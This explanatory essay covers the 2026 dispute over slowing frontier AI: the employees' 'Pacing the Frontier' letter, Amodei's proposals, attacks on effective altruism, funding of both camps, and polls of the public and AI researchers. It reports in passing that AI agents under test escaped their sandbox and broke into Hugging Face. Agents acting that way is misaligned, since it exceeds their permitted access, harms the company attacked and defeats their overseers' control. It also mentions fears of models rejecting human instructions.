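While the super PACs were paying for advertisements about immigration and the cost of living, the dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction resumed. Most of the people who asked for a pause in 2023 worked outside the leading laboratories, but in 2026 researchers at those laboratories asked for a way to slow AI down, and several of their chief executives then backed them. The counter-movement could no longer easily reply that those calling for a slowdown did not understand the technology, and many of its members instead asked who was funding the warnings.

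### From July to September

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. A week later more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a collective slowdown.

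Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the signatories were not asking anyone to stop, or even to slow down yet. The letter did not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it, which made it easier to sign. But signatories had to prove where they worked, and they included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 331 at OpenAI, 192 at Google and 63 at Meta, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

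On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts on X drew more than 170 million views. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him telling the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die". The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reported that two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced soon afterwards that they had left too. Engels had moved to METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

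In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI reliably do what its makers intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarised the three steps he had proposed. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, democratic governments and the industry would set the pace together, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

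### The alliance divides

Elon Musk called Amodei "right". Sam Altman said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Musk had signed the call for a pause in 2023, and Altman had asked the Senate to require licences that year. But Musk had since helped to elect a president who opposed safety rules, and OpenAI had fought California's SB 1047. Musk and Altman's support for a slower pace deprived the counter-movement of two of its most famous potential allies.

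On the day the employees' letter appeared, Mark Zuckerberg took the opposite view in a *Wall Street Journal* article, "The AI Future Is for Everyone". He wrote that he was puzzled that so many people building AI kept talking about doom. He argued that it was dangerous to believe AI could be safe only if a few people held extreme power over it. But Shengjia Zhao, whom Zuckerberg had hired from OpenAI to be Meta's chief scientist, signed the letter and commented that AI was "progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

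Zuckerberg's objection is the respectable form of an old fear in the counter-movement, that whoever gets the power to stop dangerous AI will also use it to stop rivals. The signatories gave him some reason to worry, because they asked for a brake without proposing who should control it. But a brake on only the most advanced companies would not by itself concentrate power, because it would let the companies behind them narrow the gap. Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Zuckerberg could have gained from such a rule, though one that held every company to the same speed would have kept Meta behind.

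Huxiu reports two harsher reactions. A think-tank scholar told the signatories to slow down themselves if they liked, but found it intolerable that they wanted the government to limit the whole industry. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News noted that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, had just reached the top of a ranking, and wondered whether the American companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. That could explain why executives signed, but it explains less well why hundreds of employees did, since their shares would lose value if their companies slowed down.

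OpenAI had also signed Nvidia's letter in favour of open weights, which appeared four days before this one. The two positions are compatible for now, because limiting automated research at a few companies does not stop anybody from publishing weaker models. They will conflict if a published model ever becomes good enough to do AI research by itself, since nobody could make the people who had downloaded it obey the limit.

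### "The whole thing is a hoax"

On 14 September Donald Trump called in to the summit of the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts, on the phone of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump said "The robots will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). On his own social network he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president, and he compared the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" to the claims of Russian interference in the 2016 election and to his impeachments.

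Trump's other argument against a slowdown was that it would help China. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Chinese government also rejected the proposal, which it saw as a move against China. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and Beijing called his proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's third step, an agreement between the two countries, therefore looked unlikely that month, but within two weeks they had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

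The president also had a domestic reason. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports concern in the administration that slower development could bring down the US stock market, which AI companies' shares had lifted.

Trump's certainty was also a return to an earlier position. In 2025 officials had spoken as if the dangers were greatly exaggerated, but by May 2026 Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described that as a view they used to share. After the July attack, that view was harder to defend as a claim about the evidence. Nothing that happened that summer showed that AI would destroy humanity, but calling the danger a "hoax" implies that the people warning of it know it is false, and more than a thousand people had signed their names to the contrary.

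### How effective altruism became the target

The attack on effective altruism had begun a year earlier. In September 2025 Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025) quoted an unnamed former defence official who accused Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, of placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism" in government and think tanks. Matheny had told a conference of effective altruists in 2017 that junior government jobs could carry great influence. RAND replied that he valued a wide range of views, and that extinction was "not the lens" through which it studied AI. RAND's record supports the reply, because under Matheny it published the exercise in which teams planning a biological attack gained no significant advantage from language models.

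Sacks supplied the slogan "Doomer Industrial Complex". By November 2025, according to Roytburg (2025), he was using it to blame the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a network of billionaires. In September 2026 he applied it to groups with links to effective altruism that wanted tougher rules. That week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X above an image of Trump saluting, and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had complained of effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in February, during a dispute with Anthropic over what the armed forces could do with its models. That dispute gave the Pentagon a grievance against the company that was unrelated to extinction.

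A White House memo, which Axios disclosed, followed later in September. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that the memo describes effective altruism as alarmist, globalist and cult-like. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports the further charge that effective altruists prefer "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do fund more humane treatment of farmed shrimp, because farmers kill enormous numbers of shrimp and a small amount of money can spare many of them pain.

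Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, made the most developed argument. In an essay for The Free Press, an American news site, he accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited Sam Bankman-Fried, who promised to spend his fortune protecting humanity and went to prison for fraud, as a warning about what such promises can hide. On X he compared concern for AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that the old revolutionary vanguard claimed to know the inevitable course of history, that the new one claims to know its probable course, and that both conclude an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good.

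Sankar is right that people who fear extinction can talk themselves into accepting a great deal of control, and Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" shows how the reasoning goes. But Sankar's comparison of the employees to revolutionaries fails on certainty, the point he stresses. A revolutionary who is sure of the future has no reason to ask permission, whereas the employees asked an elected government to act because they did not know what would happen. His conclusion would also condemn the agencies that approve medicines and aircraft. And a few companies, including Palantir, which sells AI to the armed forces, are already making decisions about AI on everybody's behalf.

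Effective altruism was an easy target. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of its members placed themselves on the left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated. It also has no leader to respond on its behalf. Attacking it gave Trump's supporters a reason to distrust the warnings without considering them. This helped the counter-movement because many of those supporters also disliked big technology companies.

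Several replies came from inside the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI for years. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $2.6 billion from its donors will save more than 340,000 lives, or about $7,600 per life. These replies address the charge that the movement cares nothing for people, but not the objection from Sacks, which was only to its work on AI. That work has been influential. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the movement's New York conference in October, said that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously today.

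Some critics attacked both camps. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that effective altruism gave very rich people a moral excuse for becoming richer, and describes the White House's supporters in Silicon Valley as techno-fascists.

An idea can be true regardless of who first funded it. Turing worried about machines taking control half a century before effective altruism existed, and Geoffrey Hinton reached his view through his own work on neural networks. Scribner also notes that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, although the company's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement.

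### The researchers who opposed a slowdown

Yann LeCun disputed the warnings themselves. In an interview with Fortune at the start of October, he blamed the summer's incidents on leaky sandboxes. *I think he’s completely deluded* (Constantin, 2026) takes its title from LeCun's remark about Amodei and reports that he called effective altruism "super toxic".

LeCun explained his reasons more fully in Seoul on 12 October (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He called an AI takeover science fiction, saying that present systems are not clever enough and that AI improves gradually, in many separate fields. He also said that developers can adjust language models so that they do not give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

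His explanation of the July attack is largely correct. But even the best-funded laboratory in the world can build a leaky sandbox, so someone has to set the safety standards he mentioned, and the present ones are mostly voluntary. He also said in Seoul that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. That exception matters because AI research consists largely of those two activities, and the signatories of the July letter were worried about AI that does AI research.

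Andrew Ng, who had called the new warnings dismaying, preferred better testing to a slower pace. The economist Tyler Cowen, who signed Andreessen Horowitz's letter to President Biden in 2023, argued in The Free Press that slowing AI down would not necessarily make it safer. One reason it might not is that safety researchers learn most from the newest systems, and cannot study a problem that appears only in more capable models until somebody has built one. This is a good objection to a long pause, but Amodei's proposal partly meets it, because he wanted researchers to have more time with each new model before using it to build the next.

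### Ten thousand posts

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies for neglecting safety, tried to find out who was leading the attacks. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published on the site Model Republic, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that were spreading the message. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included describing effective altruism as a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time but became much more common straight after Coxon resigned.

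Johnston found that many of the most active accounts belonged to overlapping groups with ties to the industry or the White House. He names Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the *All-In* podcast. He also names two advocacy groups, Innovation Council Action, which has ties to the podcast, and Alliance for the Future. Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded e/acc, helped start Alliance for the Future in 2024, and the group does not have to disclose its donors. But some of the heaviest posters, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known connection with the industry. Jim Stewartson, a commentator on the left, dismissed the fears as industry hype.

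Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much". His analysis shows that people with a stake in the outcome were among the loudest, but it cannot show that they were coordinating, because he chose the accounts for having spread the message. If 5,000 accounts criticised safety groups in September and 50 of them had ties to the industry, a search for the most active might return 30 accounts, 20 of them with such ties, because people who work on AI policy post about it all day. Two-thirds of the sample would then be insiders, compared with 1% of everyone who held the opinion. These figures are invented, but any search for the loudest voices has this problem.

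The timing is also weak evidence of coordination. A post with 170 million views will draw replies from thousands of people within a few days, even if they have never spoken to one another. To show coordination, a researcher would need to find shared instructions, payments for posts, or near-identical wording that appeared faster than people could have copied it. Johnston, whose organisation is on the side under attack, looked only at its opponents. A fairer study would also run the same searches on accounts that praised Coxon.

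He was open about part of this, writing that many well-funded groups are trying to bring AI risk to the public's attention and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

### Who pays the safety groups?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It based this allegation on the funding of the groups involved, the careers of the people behind them, and the timing of events.

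| Group | What it did in 2026 | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Encode AI | Helped to organise the employees' letter | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Future of Life Institute |
| Guidelight AI Standards | Helped to organise the employees' letter | The Review names none |
| METR | Investigated the Hugging Face attack | Audacious Project, a charitable programme run by the conference organiser TED |
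| Redwood Research | Investigated the attack with METR | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Future of Life Institute, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund |

The Review is right that a few donors who share a philosophy have paid for much of the work on AI safety. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. But the Review overstates Tallinn's role by calling him the leader of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded but whose president is Max Tegmark. The institute's largest gift, in 2021, came from Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency founder who proposed a milder version of e/acc.

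The Review could also have made more of a conflict of interest involving two of the donors. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. If AI rules helped Anthropic against its rivals, both men, or the charities they give their shares to, would gain. This is the strongest version of the charge, but it would be stronger if the groups they fund had asked for rules that spare Anthropic. Instead, Encode helped to organise a request to slow all the leading companies, and Tallinn signed the 2023 call for a pause when Anthropic was about to train larger models.

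The Review's evidence about people is weaker than its evidence about money. For instance, it notes that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2014 and started a student society for the movement in 2015. If anything, this suggests that her concern came long before the job, as one would expect if she were sincere. The Review also traces Guidelight's founders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to a charity and to the Roots of Progress Institute, a non-profit that promotes technological progress and is therefore an unlikely source of "doomers". Both men had also worked at OpenAI, which is a more obvious reason for them to have views on its conduct.

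A better check on METR is whether it ever publishes results that its supposed sponsors would dislike. In July 2025 it reported an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They expected the tools to make them faster, but took 19% longer with them. People who thought fears about AI were exaggerated cited the result for months. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though companies have given it free access and computing credits.

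The timing is good evidence that Coxon and some allies prepared the publicity beforehand. The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted him within 15 minutes, including Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts of AI catastrophe. But newspapers routinely agree with a source on when to publish, and people who want attention for a cause usually plan how to get it. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, prepared a website with a form letter when it wanted to stop SB 1047.

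None of this shows that anyone planned the summer's events as a whole. They began when OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and no effective altruist arranged that attack. The Review points out that two members of Congress introduced bills two days after the disclosure, and that Anthropic ranks first or second among their campaign contributors. Federal law bars companies from giving their own funds to candidates, so these rankings count gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. One of the bills, Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, had been public in draft since June, before the attack. It would override some state laws that safety advocates had fought for.

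The Review concedes that a slowdown "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk" and asks whether the movement has some further motive, but does not identify one.

### The same test for the accusers

The Stanford Review's method could also be used against the newspaper itself. Peter Thiel co-founded it in 1987 and later co-founded Palantir, whose chief technology officer wrote the essay against effective altruism. Sacks edited the newspaper as a student. A writer could present the article as part of a campaign run from Palantir and the White House, with no more proof than the Review has for its own claims.

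The two sides' funding looks more alike than either admits. Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First Action, and four people supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's early funds. Donors on both sides own shares in AI companies, and both sides have organisations that can hide their donors. Much of the safety side's money is easier to trace, and therefore easier to attack, because Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their grants.

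Sacks had a larger personal interest than most of the people he accused. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 449 companies with ties to AI among the investments he still held while advising the president on AI. He denied that this influenced him. He was an investor long before he criticised AI safety, so, unlike with Ng, the dates do not show that his conviction came first. He could still be sincere, because an investor who believes that regulation ruins young companies would naturally invest in them.

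Coxon gave up his job over his opinion, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares in Anthropic had vested. Amodei's position is more ambiguous. Dave Karpf, the critic of Andreessen's "Little Tech" campaign, is not an ally of the counter-movement, but he shared some of its suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Amodei's company was winning that competition, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not want the industry to police itself, and he wanted Amodei to have less power over the outcome. Karpf therefore saw the same conflict of interest as the investors did, but he took it as a reason for governments to regulate, while they took it as a reason not to.

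An earlier version of this argument appeared in 2025, when OpenAI was in court against Musk. OpenAI's lawyers suspected that Musk was behind the company's critics, and they subpoenaed Encode and Johnston's Midas Project for information about their funding. Both groups said that Musk did not fund them. A year later, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive endorsed the same essay.

### Amodei's second essay

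On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, which proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, which would have to meet specified safety standards before making their models more capable.

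The remaining principle was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, so that people could study it first, with an agency able to extend the wait. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

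He again rejected a pause because he did not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed an American company by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. If Chinese companies did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to four generations of models. The real loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait. But the calculation shows why the proposal depends on either an agreement with China or a large lead.

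Sacks had already made his argument in August, when Amodei and Hassabis were supporting a supervisory body for AI. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), another partisan piece, quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where people queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests, that China would win, and that the rules would become "pure regulatory capture". He had a fair point about the queue, since testing before release takes time and an agency might be slow. The charge of capture is weaker against a waiting period than against a licence, because Amodei's waiting period would fall on companies with powerful new models, and his own company would be among the first to wait. The charge fits the requirements for audits and evaluators better, since a rich company can afford them more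 easily than a poor one.

The same piece also quotes Sacks as saying that his "biggest worry" is a company that trains a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He criticises Anthropic for training its model, Claude, in a way that moves in that direction. Safety advocates have warned about machines that no longer obey their makers since Bostrom, so Sacks seems to disagree with them less about whether this could happen than about who would cause it and whether the government could prevent it.

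Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He objected that Amodei had spent pages on how to control AI and none on how to control the officials who would have that power. He also expected the large laboratories, with their many lawyers, to write the rules. Others compared Anthropic's delay with Google's release of four frontier models since mid-October. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine *National Review*, described the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly".

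Some of the cool response came from people who wanted stronger measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded the same night that the law should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed the safety debate for years, thought Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company that was itself racing towards superintelligence.

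Mowshowitz also noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes any broad override of state laws and presents his five principles as a minimum. That condition matters to the investors because the donors to Leading the Future had spent more than a year and tens of millions of dollars seeking a national law to replace the states' rules. The most prominent proposal before the new Congress would leave those rules in place.

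## Have the public and AI experts been persuaded?

Since 2023 the counter-movement has tried to convince voters and scientists that warnings of extinction are mistaken. Most Americans were worried about AI before the movement had fully formed, and they still are. AI researchers disagree widely, but the typical researcher takes the danger more seriously than Yann LeCun or Andrew Ng does.

### What Americans have told pollsters

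For several years, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 38% in December 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52% in August 2023, when Pew surveyed 11,201 adults, and was 50% in June 2025.

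The jump in concern came in the months of the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Millions of people also used a chatbot for the first time in those months, so Pew's figures can't show whether the warnings or the chatbots mattered more. Concern then hardly changed for two years, while Marc Andreessen published his manifesto, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Donald Trump returned to office.

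The best evidence that anyone became less worried comes from Gallup's surveys with Bentley University. In 2023, 40% of Americans said that AI did more harm than good, and a year later 31% did. Most of the others chose "equal amounts" of both. The counter-movement may have contributed to the drop, but so may a year of using chatbots without disaster. Gallup's 2025 poll, in the table below, suggests that people still wanted rules for AI.

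News reports give the later figures. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) covers the 2025 YouGov poll, and KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) covers NBC's September poll. For October 2026, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers the AP-NORC poll, and Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) covers the ABC News and *Washington Post* poll.

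| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,415 adults | Does AI put humanity's future at risk? | 61% yes, 22% no |
| Spring 2025 | Gallup, about 3,100 adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
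| September 2026 | NBC News, over 7,000 adults | More worried or more excited about AI? | 70% more worried |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast" |
| October 2026 | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| November 2026 | NBC exit poll of voters | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | Two-thirds more harm |

The questions behind the table's figures differ too much for the figures to be read as a steady climb. In the ABC poll, 57% and 42% add up to 99%, so almost nobody took a middle position. Gallup offered a middle answer, and more than half of its respondents chose it. People who think AI does equal good and harm have to pick a side when a poll offers only two answers, which could account for much of the gap between Gallup's 31% and ABC's 57%. For the same reason, NBC's 70% is not proof that worry has risen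 by 20 points since Pew's last figure.

The exit poll also leaves out adults who did not vote. According to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), NBC planned to interview people outside more than 450 polling places in 15 states with competitive Senate races, and to reach others by phone and online. It expected more than 75,000 respondents in all. That is a very large sample, but the president's party lost badly that year, and voters who are angry about the state of the country may be gloomier about AI too.

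Fear of extinction in particular seems to have changed little. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI put humanity's future at risk. In the autumn of 2026, 64% of voters told Blue Rose Research, the pollster David Shor's firm, that AI was somewhat or very likely to be able to threaten humanity's survival. The wordings differ slightly, but they are close enough that a large rise or fall is unlikely. YouGov asked whether AI would destroy humanity, not only whether it could, and a small majority still thought it likely. In the same survey, 85% of chatbot users found the chatbots at least somewhat helpful, so many people evidently use the technology while fearing its long-term effects.

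Polls on slowing AI need the same care. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A widely shared post that month or the next claimed that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured "slowing or stopping" AI. That figure combines people who would accept Dario Amodei's waiting period with people who want a ban, so it can't be read as support for either position alone.

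### Twenty-second out of 39

An opinion affects politics only if people care about it enough to change their vote, or at least to complain to their representative. Pollsters call this salience. Shor's firm ranks 39 issues by their importance to voters. Mowshowitz reprints Shor's report that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. After that rise, AI ranked 22nd, roughly level with crime.

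In CNN's exit poll, 39% of voters named the economy as their top concern, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. These add up to 100%, so AI was either missing from the list or chosen by almost nobody. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules, was sceptical that the shift against AI would look as large after adjusting for how much people care about the issue.

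Low salience helps the counter-movement, because a senator can vote against a popular safety bill without much fear if few people will remember the vote at the next election. It also helps explain why poll results on SB 1047 depended so much on the wording of the questions.

But the alliance still has reason to worry. If AI became one of the five or six issues that decide elections, candidates who opposed the majorities in the table would begin to lose votes. The industry's victories in safe seats don't show that it could protect them from that.

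### Do the arguments change minds?

Polls show what people think, but testing whether an argument changes their views takes a randomised experiment. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, a source of present harm, or a benefit. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants much more from the start.

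In the experiments, talk of extinction didn't distract ordinary readers from real problems, contrary to a complaint made by critics of AI's present harms in 2023 and borrowed by some investors. The experiments leave open whether it distracts legislators, who have limited time and can pass only a few bills. They also measured opinions straight after people had read a few headlines, and such effects usually fade.

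Arguments about jobs convince people without changing what they want the government to do. In three experiments published in 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. The workers came to see automation as a bigger threat to American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same. She and Anil Menon later gave 2,440 adults forecasts that AI able to transform the economy would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the nearest date did not measurably raise support for retraining or a universal basic income.

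The counter-movement relies most on the argument about China. Shor reported that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI "even when primed about risk from China". This suggests the argument has not won over most voters, but it does not measure the argument's effect. If, to use invented figures, 75% of voters supported action when nobody mentioned China and 60% still did after hearing about it, the argument would have reduced support by 15 points, a very large effect for one sentence, and Shor's statement would still be true. To measure the effect, a pollster would need to leave China out for a randomly chosen half of the sample and compare the two halves.

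Wording had a moderate effect on support for a pause. In 2023 YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported one, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked 2,444 adults in more neutral terms and found 51% in favour and 25% against. If the public heard the other side's case fairly, support would probably fall by about the same seven to ten points, which would still leave the safety advocates well ahead.

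Public events are a poor test of persuasion because people choose whether to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a Harvard event where the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5% before anyone spoke. AI researchers had given 16.2% in answer to a similar question. Whether or not the event changed opinions, safety advocates there were mostly talking to people who already agreed with them.

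### What moved people in 2026

The timing suggests that events made AI more salient. It climbed the list of issues after Coxon's resignation, which followed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. This does not prove that the resignation caused the rise, but no other explanation fits a rise of that size in a single week as well. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes concern growing over a year, amid a series of AI-enabled hacks and a backlash against data centres.

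Data centres may have affected public opinion more than the hacks did, because people can see them. Two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building new ones, and even more opposed having one in their own community. On election day 43 cities voted to restrict them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans did not want one nearby either.

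People who expect AI to do more harm than good are also more likely to oppose data centres. Fear of AI could lead people to oppose the buildings, but dislike of the noise, water use and electricity bills could equally turn people against AI. In earlier CBS polling, worries about the environment and resources drove much of the scepticism, which suggests that the second explanation accounts for a good part of the link.

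Fears about jobs are even more widespread. In Shor's figures, 80% of voters expected AI to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, compared with the 64% who saw a possible threat to survival. CBS's September poll found people hopeful about scientific advances but worried about work. A voter who told NBC that AI will do more harm than good may therefore have been thinking of extinction, losing their job or a new substation nearby, and the answer doesn't show which.

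The counter-movement can therefore claim little credit for public opinion. Its arguments about extinction and China do little to address people's worries about jobs or electricity bills. Worry might have grown faster without its campaign, and polls cannot rule that out. The campaign may also have increased worry, because Andreessen and his allies spent years telling Americans that the heads of the big AI laboratories wanted to rig the rules for profit. People who believe that may well distrust the laboratories, and they may conclude that the government should control them.

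### What researchers say about extinction

The evidence about experts is better, because the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost the same questions four times since 2016. It sent its two latest surveys to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey. AI Impacts collected answers to the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, summarises them.

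| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Replies | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 counted |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on wording | 51%, all wordings combined |
| Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | By 2047 | By 2042 |

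The median is the middle answer, so half of the respondents gave that figure or more. The mean is higher because some gave very large numbers. The question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who expected people to survive but lose all control of their future would also have given a high figure.

A small shift in opinion is enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few choose anything in between, and the median jumps as soon as half of the respondents give at least 10%. The share doing so was already between 38% and 51% in 2023. The mean, which moves more smoothly, rose by only about two percentage points.

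### Who answers, and what they are asked

Nine out of ten researchers did not reply to the 2024 survey, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. If a third of all researchers were worried, and they were twice as likely to answer as the rest, they would make up half of the replies. This is called non-response bias, and a larger sample does not fix it.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, set out her precautions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents could earn $50, which gave people without strong feelings a reason to take part. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. Her best check was to look only at people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very intelligent machines. They are unlikely to have responded to promote a cause they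 had barely considered, yet their median was also 5%.

Only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the subject, which is a persuasive reply to the claim that committed safety advocates produced the result. It is a weaker reply to the opposite concern, that researchers stay away because they think such surveys are propaganda. In 2024 Grace asked people who had declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from research like hers. Her group has links to the AI safety community, and some of the people she wrote to would have known this.

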